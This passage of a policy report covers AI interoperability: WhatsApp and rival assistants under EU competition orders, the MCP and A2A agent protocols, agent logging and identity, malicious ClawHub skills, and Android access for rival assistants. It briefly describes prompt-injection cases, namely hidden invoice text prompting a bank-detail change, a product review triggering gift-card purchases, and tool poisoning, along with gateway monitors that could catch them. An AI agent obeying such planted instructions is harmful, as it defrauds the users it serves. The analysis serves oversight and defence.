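Meta can't read personal messages, so it looks for other signs of abuse, such as an account that suddenly writes to hundreds of strangers. It also relies on user reports, which send Meta the last few messages from the reported contact. This gives moderators some evidence without breaking the encryption for everyone else.

If Ben turns out to be a fraudster, Anna can report him to Meta, which can stop delivering his messages to her because its servers carry them. But only BirdyChat can close his account or check whether he is also cheating people there. BirdyChat might also notice him first, for instance, if he opened fifty accounts in an afternoon. Article 7 does not require either company to warn the other. It also limits the personal data that Meta may exchange with an outside provider to what is strictly necessary for the connection. That protects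 privacy, but it may make the companies reluctant to share information about suspicious users.

Meta has explained that if an outside provider routed its users through its own server instead of connecting them directly to WhatsApp, Meta would lose technical details about each connection that help it recognise spammers and scammers. Even with a direct connection, Meta has to rely on the provider to check who opens accounts. Fraudsters can therefore look for the provider that checks least, as they can with telephone carriers.

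Meta can act against a whole provider as well as a single user. Article 7 lets a gatekeeper take measures against outside providers that endanger the security, integrity or privacy of its service, if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper justifies them. This resembles the Carterfone rule for telephone equipment. It is sensible in principle, but it has not yet been tested on a large wave of fraud, because only two small apps are involved and users must turn the feature on themselves.

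Keeping the feature off by default is probably the most effective protection against spam, since a stranger on BirdyChat can't reach someone who has never enabled BirdyChat. It is also the biggest obstacle to leaving WhatsApp, because Ben can move to BirdyChat without losing touch with his friends only if every one of them changes two settings.

### The ban on rival assistants

Article 7 gives providers of AI assistants no right to connect to WhatsApp, because an assistant is not a messaging service. They joined as businesses instead, using the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets companies connect their own systems to the service. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that the assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024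 and Perplexity in April 2025. People could message an assistant much as they would a friend, and could try another by messaging a different contact.

Meta then changed its terms. The main dates come from Schrepel's account and the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans general-purpose assistants from the interface, at once for new providers |
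| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an antitrust investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for assistants already on WhatsApp |
| February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its preliminary objections |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta replaces the ban with a fee for each message |
| April 2026 | The Commission announces that it intends to order Meta to restore access |
| 13 May 2026 | Start of the month of free access that Meta offers during talks |
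| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |

Meta said that the assistants placed a "burden on its systems and support teams", as quoted in *AI bots can't use WhatsApp anymore* by the software company ProcessOne. It also argued that it had not designed the interface for standalone assistants, according to UC Today's *The Fight for the AI Layer*. The first reason is plausible, because a person may send an assistant dozens of questions a day but ask an airline about a flight twice a year. But Meta could have reduced the load by limiting the number of messages, without excluding every competitor of its own assistant, Meta AI. Unlike AT&T's defence of its network, Meta's reasons did not include a claim of harm to users.

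The ban also showed how easily one company can cut users off from another company's assistant. People who used Copilot on WhatsApp could keep using it in Microsoft's own app, but Microsoft told them their conversations would not carry over because they had never signed in to a Microsoft account.

### The Italian and European orders

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it widened the case to cover the new terms. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* says the authority considered suspending the terms so that rivals could launch assistants on WhatsApp, and barring further changes that gave Meta AI more prominence at competitors' expense. The authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025. The Commission initially left Italy out of its own case but later added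 it, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

The fee that replaced the ban ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. A provider whose assistant sent one user ten replies a day would pay Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month for that user. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that rivals could not sustain such a fee and that it therefore still kept them out in practice.

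The June order is an interim measure, a temporary order that the Commission can issue when waiting for a full investigation might cause serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Meta had five working days to restore the terms in force before 15 October 2025, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

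Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that European businesses that pay for the same product would be subsidising OpenAI and other very large companies (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some force, because somebody has to pay for handling the messages and any abuse that comes with them, and Schrepel found no earlier Commission order of this type that set the price at zero. The order leaves open what fee Meta could lawfully charge.

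According to Schrepel, the legal reasoning also matters for other platforms. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company that refused to share its infrastructure generally broke the law only if rivals could not do without it. In the 2025 *Android Auto* case, the EU's highest court dropped that condition for infrastructure built for others to use. The Commission applied the new approach to WhatsApp and added that a dominant company that has voluntarily opened such a platform cannot later argue that access would reduce its incentive to invest.

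This could make companies more cautious about opening up. Suppose the wholesaler's mail company wants to let outside agents into its system for six months and withdraw access if attacks increase. If the company is dominant, its lawyers may warn that the trial could be hard to end. This risk shouldn't be exaggerated, because Meta excluded a whole class of competitors rather than a single assistant that had caused harm. Still, the company would be safer if it wrote the security conditions for withdrawing access into its terms before the trial began.

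The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. All the findings are provisional, and the main investigation has no legal deadline.

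### Who can oversee an outside assistant

When Anna asks ChatGPT a question on WhatsApp, OpenAI can read the conversation despite the encryption because it is the recipient. It can look for signs that its model is giving dangerous advice and can change the model. Meta hosts OpenAI's end of the conversation on its own servers, which decrypt the messages for OpenAI. Meta could therefore scan the messages in principle, but it handles them on OpenAI's behalf, and OpenAI, as a competitor, would have good reason to object if Meta went through ChatGPT users' questions.

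| Anna's conversation | Who can read it | Who can take a complaint | Who can cut off the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a friend on WhatsApp | Anna and the friend; Meta sees messages that either of them reports | Meta | Meta |
| With Ben on BirdyChat | Anna and Ben, and any features that their apps run on decrypted messages | Meta or BirdyChat | Meta on WhatsApp; BirdyChat on its own service |
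| With ChatGPT on WhatsApp | Anna and OpenAI; Meta's servers also handle readable messages | OpenAI or Meta | Meta on WhatsApp; OpenAI everywhere |
| With Meta AI | Anna and Meta | Meta | Meta |

Meta AI is the simplest case to oversee because one company runs both the messaging service and the assistant, receives complaints and can fix faults. This largely fits the argument for lock-in. But Meta would also be judging its own product, and during the ban WhatsApp users had no other assistant on the service to compare with Meta AI.

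A complaint about ChatGPT on WhatsApp may go to Meta, which can do less about it than OpenAI can. If Anna reports the account, Meta can suspend it on WhatsApp, but it can't correct the model or protect people who use ChatGPT elsewhere. OpenAI can do both if it learns of the problem. The Commission's order restores the old terms of access but doesn't require anyone to pass complaints on.

The order may also make Meta hesitate to suspend a rival. Before October 2025, assistants had to follow the same terms as other businesses, so Meta should still be able to act against one that breaks them. But a suspension might look like a way around the order and lead to a large fine. Meta would also gain commercially from exaggerating a rival's faults. An independent body that could examine the evidence quickly would help with both problems, because Meta could defend a justified suspension and the rival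 could challenge an unjustified one.

Assistants also affect people who never chose to use them. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, describes how messaging apps with end-to-end encryption now include assistants that summarise messages and write replies. If Ben's app had one, it could process Anna's messages without her knowledge. She would not know whom to complain to, and Meta would see only ordinary encrypted traffic from BirdyChat.

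Some companies are trying to restore privacy by running the assistant in a system where even its provider can't read conversations. The Cross-Border Data Forum analyses one such design and sums up the provider's position as "cannot read, cannot moderate". Automated checks still run inside the system, but staff can't look through conversations for new kinds of failure. If many assistants worked this way, user reports would become much more important, and it would matter more that they reached the right company.

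### Why the duty stops at messaging

The DMA required the Commission to consider whether to extend Article 7 to social networks, which would let someone leave Facebook for a smaller network and still follow friends who stayed. In April 2026 the Commission decided against it for now. An outside study, finished in December 2025, had found such connections technically feasible, with varying difficulty. However, its interviews and a survey in all 27 EU countries gave mixed results on whether people wanted them. The Commission also thought it was too early to judge how Article 7 was working for messaging.

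The study raised the possibility that connections could instead further entrench companies that were already strong, according to MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026). CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had also seen no need for an extension in its *DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the decision a missed opportunity. Its *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) argues that large-scale demand won't appear until people see real progress towards connected networks. It also rejects technical complexity as an excuse, because decentralised networks such as Mastodon already exchange posts through a shared protocol and the EU required messaging interoperability despite serious technical and privacy challenges.

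The point about demand is the stronger one. People find it hard to say in a survey whether they would use something they have never seen, and low use of the WhatsApp link would prove little while the link stays off by default. The point about complexity matters less because the Commission's own study accepted that connections were feasible. The Commission also reasonably wanted more evidence from messaging, since only two apps had connected, both less than six months earlier.

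Oversight is easier on social networks than on WhatsApp because most posts are not end-to-end encrypted. A network could read and remove a post from outside without waiting for a user to report it. The study also considered vertical interoperability, which would let outside companies offer services on a large network, including content moderation. Consumers were more interested in this than in connections between networks, although the companies and other groups interviewed were less clear about its uses. FOTI, a think tank that favours opening social networks, warns that without intervention the AI agents plugging into them will belong to the dominant companies. An outside moderation service, not controlled by the network's owner, could give users a check on those agents. The Commission plans its next review of the DMA for 2029.

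## Shared protocols for agents: MCP and A2A

Companies that build AI agents have largely adopted shared protocols without being ordered to, whereas the European Commission had to order Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. Both protocols make it easier to combine products from different companies. They also give every provider's agents the same message format, which should make them easier to monitor. But the messages carry much more information about the task than about who is responsible for it.

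### One disputed invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier has billed the plumbing wholesaler twice for one delivery of valves. The wholesaler's agent uses MCP to check the firm's payments, then uses A2A to claim a refund from the supplier's agent, which comes from another provider.

In MCP, the client is part of the agent's harness, and the server is software that gives access to the accounting package. The client first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, and the model picks "find payments". The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that the client attach its name and version to every request, and the protocol does not verify them. Any program could use the name of a well-known agent, so the *Overview* warns developers not to rely on the name for security. Requests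 have no standard field for the user or the model.

The agent also needs permission. The owner signs in to the accounting service, which issues a token, and the client attaches the token to each request. The token is usually the best evidence of who is behind a request, because it belongs to an account. But if all the firm's staff and agents share one login, no one can tell from the accounting log which of them made a request. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) describes a broad shared credential as the most damaging mistake a company can make here, because it undermines every other control.

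The owner may also have to approve the call itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but companies can build products that skip this step. MCP has no standard field for telling the server that the owner clicked "approve", so only the harness has that information.

The client now calls the tool with the supplier's name and a date range, and the server returns two payments for the same delivery. The harness and the server can each log the call, but the protocol only recommends that the client do so.

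To claim the refund, the wholesaler's agent first reads the supplier's Agent Card, a file usually kept at a standard web address. The card lists the supplier's agent's skills, how to reach it and what login it requires. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the supplier can choose whether to sign the card. A signature lets the wholesaler's agent confirm that the card came from the domain it claims, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026).

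The wholesaler's agent then sends its claim. The supplier's agent opens a task, gives it an ID and reports its state, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". It can also pause to request more information or an authorisation. Finally, it returns a credit note. It may have used five tools and read a dozen emails to get there, but the wholesaler sees none of this. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client doesn't learn the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

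| Step | What the record can show | Who holds it | Person | Agent | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the tools | The request and the client's stated name | Accounting server | The account, if there is a login | Stated name only | No |
| Approve the call | The owner's decision | Wholesaler's harness | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harness logs it |
| Call the tool | Tool, inputs and result | Harness and accounting server | The account | Stated name on the server | Only in the harness |
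| Read the Agent Card | The supplier's description of its agent | Wholesaler's harness | No | Yes, and its domain if signed | No |
| Delegate the refund | Task ID, messages, states and result | Both companies | Only the accounts used to log in | Yes | Each company knows only its own |

If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in one model, the wholesaler could stop using that model in its own agent, but it could not tell from these records which of its suppliers' agents use the same model.

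The designers of A2A hid these details on purpose. They list "opaque execution" among the protocol's guiding principles, so that companies can cooperate without revealing how their agents work. This is reasonable for a supplier's price list or negotiating instructions, but the name and version of a model reveal much less. A2A also allows extensions, which are optional additions that an agent declares on its card. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that an agent can make an extension compulsory, and both sides must then understand it before they proceed. An extension for the model's name and version would probably be easy to write, but it would be harder to get suppliers to fill it in truthfully.

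### One monitor for many providers

Suppose a company uses 50 tools and agents from four providers. If each provider's agents connected to each tool differently, a monitoring program might have to handle 200 kinds of connection, whereas with MCP it needs to handle only one.

Such a monitor usually runs in a gateway, a program through which all the company's agents reach their tools. Since July 2026, every MCP request sent over the web has had to state the request type and tool name in its header, the part that network equipment reads first. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can therefore direct or block requests without reading the rest of their contents. A company could, for example, stop all its agents from changing suppliers' bank details after 6 p.m., regardless of provider.

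A gateway that also reads the contents of messages could detect more. In the example of the invoice with white text, the mail server would return the hidden instruction through the gateway, and the agent's request to change the bank details would follow seconds later. The monitor would record both events even if the model's provider missed the connection. This is a strong argument for openness, because the wholesaler could buy the monitor from a company with no stake in the model's reputation.

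The client writes the header itself, so a gateway can't treat it as proof of what the request contains. Servers have to reject a request whose header and contents disagree, and Nwodo and Garg recommend treating any mismatch as a security event. They also point out that a call blocked by the gateway never reaches the tool, so the gateway has to keep its own record or the most important attempts could be missing from the log.

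Some activity never reaches a gateway. MCP can connect an agent to a tool on the same computer without using the network, and many agents can run commands or operate a web browser directly. The company must also know which connections it has. Nwodo and Garg describe an illustrative company with about 50 MCP servers, where a single product appears under roughly seven addresses. The company's list of connections doesn't show who owns each one or which ones handle real customers' data.

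A gateway at the wholesaler can monitor only the wholesaler's own traffic. A common format makes it much easier to combine the records of many firms, but neither MCP nor A2A requires anyone to share them.

### OpenTelemetry and the shared trace

A log of MCP calls also leaves out most of what happens between them. To record those steps, developers increasingly use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. The record of one job is called a trace, and it is divided into spans, one for each step, such as a call to a model or a tool. Every span includes the trace's ID and the ID of the span that started it, so an investigator can put the steps in order even if several programs recorded them.

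This became more important in July 2026, when a new version of MCP removed sessions so that any copy of a server could answer any request. Servers had been able to give a series of requests a session number, which was a simple way to see that ten calls belonged to one job. The change suits large services but removes that record. The Model Context Protocol (2026) change list sets out conventions for passing an OpenTelemetry trace number with a request, though the number remains optional. The new version also begins to phase out MCP's own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry.

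A2A guidance from 2025 similarly recommends that both companies' agents pass on trace numbers. In an example from the software company Splunk, one agent plans a job, another does the research, and a single trace shows the steps of both. However, both agents run in the same script. When the agents belong to different companies, the supplier would have to choose to send its spans to the wholesaler, and would often have commercial reasons not to.

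OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI fill an important gap by providing standard names for the provider, agent, tool and model. They also distinguish the model that a program requested from the one that produced the response. In early 2026, however, the project still labelled the conventions "under development", so the names could change. The conventions also left out the text of prompts and tool results unless a developer chose to record it. This protects privacy, but a trace without the text would not show the hidden instruction in the invoice.

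Nwodo and Garg warn against treating a trace as an audit record. Companies often keep traces for only a short time and for only a sample of jobs, because they use them mainly to find faults and delays. An audit record has to cover every request and last for years in some industries. They propose that each record should include:

- the user, the agent and any other software acting for them, with the links between them
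- the server, the tool and the inputs, with sensitive details removed
- the decision to allow or refuse the request, and the rule behind it
- the data that the request touched and the result
- the trace number

This would answer most questions about the disputed invoice. But the list has no separate item for the model or its version, which a company would need first if it had to find every task an unsafe model had carried out.

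### Identity and incident reports

The protocols have precise messages for technical failures, such as a nonexistent tool in MCP or a failed task in A2A. But when an agent pays a fraudster, the server marks the result "complete", and both companies' logs record a success. Neither protocol has a standard way for the wholesaler to tell the other side that its agent caused harm.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes incident reporting in a wider set of proposals for agent infrastructure, which it defines as systems and shared rules outside the agent that shape what it can do. These work much as traffic lights and speed cameras do alongside driver training. Several of the proposals could help fill the gaps in MCP and A2A.

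Their agent ID would identify an instance, which is one copy of an agent working for a particular user with its own history, tools and memory. Identifying instances matters because two firms can use the same product with very different permissions. Identity binding would link the instance to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification would attach claims that someone has checked, such as which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without approval. They also propose rollbacks, which would let a company undo an agent's actions.

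If the supplier's agent had such an ID, the wholesaler could report the exact instance that caused a problem, and the supplier could find the right logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. As with STIR/SHAKEN signatures on telephone calls, a genuine ID wouldn't show that the request is honest.

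IDs are useful only once other companies recognise them, but Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks and oversight layers, which let a user step in and stop an agent, help even if few others adopt them. So the wholesaler can improve its own controls now, while IDs and incident reports require competitors to agree.

A reporting address might be the easiest place to start. Many websites already publish a file called security.txt that lists where researchers can report security flaws. An Agent Card could carry a similar address for reports of harm. The wholesaler would then not have to search for the right department, but the supplier could still ignore the report, and the address would not help a victim who doesn't know that an agent was involved.

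The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up some of these problems in February 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its early work was mainly requests for advice. One asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, with answers due in March. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access, and took comments until April. The paper considered MCP among other standards.

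NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but governments and large companies often write them into contracts. Those contracts could matter a good deal, because a large buyer can refuse an agent that keeps no usable records, while the wholesaler has little bargaining power.

### What researchers found in servers and add-ons

Anyone can write an MCP server, so quality varies. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reports automated checks of 1,899 open-source servers. The checks found ordinary security weaknesses in 7.2% of them and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the model that reads it. Automated checks raise some false alarms, and the study did not measure how many people used each server. But an agent may connect to dozens of servers, so even a 5% rate would be worrying if users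 chose servers carelessly.

In July 2025, the security firm Knostic reported finding 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them revealed their list of tools without a login, though some may have been tests with nothing valuable behind them. Astrix, another security firm, examined more than 5,200 open-source servers that year. It found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the sign-in method on which MCP's rules are based. Anyone who copies a long-lived key can use it until someone cancels it, and the log will attribute their actions to the key's owner.

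These figures predate the July 2026 version of MCP, which tightened the login rules. For example, clients must now keep each login service's credentials separate. But authorisation is still optional, and the new rules can't fix the flaws in a carelessly written server.

OpenClaw's add-on marketplace shows the risks of openness more clearly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and works with models from many providers, so it ties users to one provider far less than most personal agents do. It became extremely popular in January 2026. Users extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, where at first anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish.

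In early February 2026, the security firm Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools and persuaded users to install software that stole passwords. In its *ToxicSkills* study the same month, the security firm Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace. It confirmed malicious content in 76 (1.9%) and found at least one critical security problem in 534 (13.4%).

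Neither the 12% nor the 1.9% figure is a reliable estimate for add-ons in general, because the two firms covered different marketplaces at slightly different times and probably counted differently. One attacker also accounts for nearly all of Koi's total. Still, both firms found dozens of harmful skills in a marketplace that was only a few weeks old.

This supports the case for lock-in, or at least for a company that checks add-ons before users can install them. Anthropic's directory works more like this, since developers submit their MCP servers to the company. It listed more than 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). No comparable study shows how many of those have weaknesses. But ClawHub could also add checks without tying users to one model. After Koi's findings, OpenClaw's developer let users report a skill and set the marketplace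 to hide any skill that more than three people had reported. The project also began scanning skills for malicious software. It had a working channel for reports within days, partly because one team controlled the marketplace, whereas no single team controls every MCP server.

### Can a widely used protocol still be fixed?

Chan and colleagues argue that insecure infrastructure becomes hard to replace once many people have adopted it. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. Engineers designed BGP in 1989 without a way for networks to check whether an announcement was true.

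In 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet companies to block YouTube. To comply, Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to YouTube's addresses over the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes. The announcement spread abroad and cut off YouTube for much of the world for about two hours. Engineers later developed signed certificates that show which network may announce an address. These certificates covered fewer than half of the routes in the main address system until 2024, and they still don't verify the whole path that traffic takes. Replacing BGP would require tens of thousands of independent networks to cooperate, and a network gains little from upgrading before the others do.

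MCP could easily go the same way. Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits, four times as many as at the start of 2026. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users, but it does suggest that a lot of software already depends on the protocol.

But so far MCP has changed much faster than BGP. The first version, released in November 2024, had no standard method of authorisation, and the maintainers added one four months later. By July 2026 they had published five versions. The latest removed the opening exchange of messages that every earlier version had required, even though this broke existing software. On this evidence, a popular protocol can still change fundamentally, at least in its first two years.

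Getting developers to adopt a new version is harder than publishing it. The database company pgEdge runs a server that supports all four older versions alongside the new one. The Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that developers using the official kit for the programming language TypeScript have to switch the new version on. Features that the maintainers mark for removal must stay for at least twelve months. A2A has the same problem. Ghumare notes that an agent treats any request without a version number as coming from version 0.3, and that one agent can offer both the old and the new version. Supporting older versions makes sense for businesses that can't upgrade immediately, but two agents that fall back to an older version lose the newer protections.

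The July version made MCP easier to run on a large scale and improved logins for companies. It did not add a verified identity for agents, and it made the client's stated name optional, though the earlier opening exchange had required it. MCP's record therefore addresses only part of Chan and colleagues' concern. The maintainers can clearly make difficult changes when developers want them, but they have not yet made one that mainly benefits outsiders.

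A concentrated market might make an open protocol safer in one respect. If the few companies that run the most popular agents refused to connect to servers without proper logins, most developers would have to upgrade. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with web browsers, which warn users about sites that lack a secure connection. A handful of browser makers could push millions of websites to improve, but no group of companies has had the same power over BGP.

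### Who decides

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block helped to found it and contributed projects of their own. A2A joined on 17 August 2026. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the move mainly brought both protocols into the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since it was founded. It names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Bloomberg, Shopify and Block among the main backers.

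The foundation's governing board controls the budget and admits new projects. At launch, the foundation's top-tier members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Technical decisions stay with each project. For MCP, a group of core maintainers, including engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI, decides which proposals to accept. When A2A joined the Linux Foundation, its steering committee had members from AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, according to the unofficial A2A Protocol Guide.

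All eight sell software or computing services to businesses, and none represents consumers, regulators or small firms like the wholesaler. Large companies have good reasons to be there, since they employ the engineers and will have to build whatever the committee agrees on. But they can steer a standard towards their own needs. The French competition authority had this kind of risk in mind when it called for open governance of standards for agent-based shopping.

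In *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the foundation answers that A2A's more than 150 partner organisations, which include direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. This is a good answer to the fear that Google or Anthropic will turn a protocol against its rivals, but a weaker one where the rivals want the same thing. Microsoft will object if a change favours Google's agents, but neither company gains much from a field recording the model behind a failed task, or from a standard way for customers to report harm. It's hard to tell from outside whether the firms have resisted such features or few people have asked for them.

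The Model Context Protocol project invites anyone with an idea to join a working group, but a formal proposal needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers. In November 2026 the project moved to two releases a year. The next is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals for it must be final by mid-January. A proposal for incident reports that missed this deadline would have to wait for the September 2027 release, unless its supporters first published it as an optional extension.

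## Android: the EU order to open phones to rival AI assistants

MCP and A2A connect an agent to software whose owner offers a connection. On a phone, an assistant also depends on the operating system, which controls whether the assistant can hear its wake word, read the screen and work inside other apps. Google, which makes Android, gives most of that access only to its own assistant, Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals the same access, with most of it due by August 2027.

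The order lets Google require rivals to obtain a certificate before they can use the most sensitive features. Google and Apple say users will still be exposed to fraud and spying, while a competition scholar objects that certification gives Google back control over its rivals. Both criticisms are partly right, and a lot depends on the terms Google has to draft by February 2027.

### What Article 6(7) requires

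The order applies Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use the operating system features that its own services use, free of charge and just as effectively. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity" of its operating system, its assistant or the features themselves, but it must justify them.

Integrity is narrower than safety. Suppose Anna asks an assistant to order her groceries, and a hidden instruction in a product review makes it add €400 of gift cards. Anna has lost money, but the operating system has worked correctly. The telephone rules known as Part 68 had the same gap, because they protected the network but not the people on the call. Much of the argument about Android is about whether a defence written for operating systems can also cover the people who use them.

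The Commission used a specification proceeding, which gives it six months to spell out how a gatekeeper must comply. It opened the proceeding on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, and took comments until 13 May. The final measures bind Google, but the Commission has not accused it of breaking the law. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this kind of proceeding can't lead to fines because it does not assess whether the gatekeeper has complied.

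About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls which AI services can compete. France's competition authority found that people often use several agents side by side. On an Android phone, though, usually only Gemini can do everything the order covers.

### One grocery order

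Suppose Anna is cooking and wants to order everything on her shopping list from the local supermarket. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, uses a similar example. Google has given Gemini the access it needs to read the list and place the order. A rival such as ChatGPT can run on Android, but only as an ordinary app in a sandbox, which keeps apps out of one another's data. Anna would have to open the rival's app, read out her list and place the order herself.

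The decision covers 11 features in four groups: invocation, context, actions and resources. Some commentators divide them differently and count 12.

Invocation features let Anna call up an assistant. With always-on hotword detection, the phone listens for a wake word even when the screen is off, so she can speak to a rival assistant without touching the phone. She will also be able to open a rival assistant from within another app by holding down the home button, and Android will pass information about what she was looking at to that assistant.

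Context features help the assistant work out what Anna needs. Many apps store data on the phone, and Google's services can search it in one place. Rivals will be able to do the same with data that Anna and the app agree to share, so an assistant could find the shopping list. Another feature, context-aware intelligence, lets an assistant offer help before she asks, such as suggesting more eggs when Ben texts that he is coming for breakfast. Ambient data is a live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. Anna could use it to point the camera at a cupboard and ask what is missing.

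Action features let the assistant place the order. If the supermarket's app offers functions such as "add to basket", the assistant can call them directly. The Commission calls this structured on-device integration, which also includes access to eight Google apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. If the supermarket's app doesn't offer such functions, the assistant can use screen automation, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and imitates Anna's taps and typing while she uses the phone for something else. System integration covers the phone's settings, so the assistant could also silence notifications until dinner is ready.

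The resource features include background execution, which lets the assistant finish the shopping order after the screen turns off. Rivals will also get equal use of the AI models that come with the phone, such as Gemini Nano, and can install their own models on the same terms as Google's. A model on the phone could read the shopping list without sending it to a server.

A rival assistant needs something from every group. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar, notes in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that a gap at any one stage would make fair competition unrealistic. If an assistant could hear Anna and read her list but could not operate the supermarket's app, she would still have to do the shopping herself.

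Google must provide all this on every brand of Android phone, and it can't reserve the features for the default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals the same function at the same time.

This makes it easier for Anna to leave an assistant she distrusts. Her shopping list stays on the phone, so she can try another assistant without moving it. But none of the 11 features transfers what Gemini has learned about her, so if she asks for "the usual", a new assistant may have to work out what she means from her old orders.

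### Certification, suspension and the bypass

Any app that has Anna's consent will be able to use six of the features. Google may require apps to meet privacy, security and integrity conditions before they can use the other five.

| Group | Open to any app | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button; wake word | None |
| Context | Ambient data | Central access to apps' data; context-aware intelligence |
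| Actions | None | Structured on-device integration; screen automation; system integration |
| Resources | The phone's own models; outside models; background execution | None |

The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial ones. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Google's own services must meet them too. According to Ribera Martínez, the conditions cover the assistant's abilities, the risks of the agent and its model, and the developer's reputation. The assistant must reason well enough to act on a user's intentions by itself and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have a process for checking how well its assistant resists them.

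Google must assess each application within four weeks. Developers can also go to an independent certifier. The European Commission sets these deadlines:

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification and invite comments |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the 11 features, in Android 18 |
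| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

A developer that applies on the first day should therefore know the result about two months before Google has to open the features.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the five restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm to users. It doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen. If Google saw an assistant buying gift cards for hundreds of people in an hour, it could presumably suspend that assistant from those features on every Android phone the same day. The order therefore preserves the quick, central response that defenders of lock-in value.

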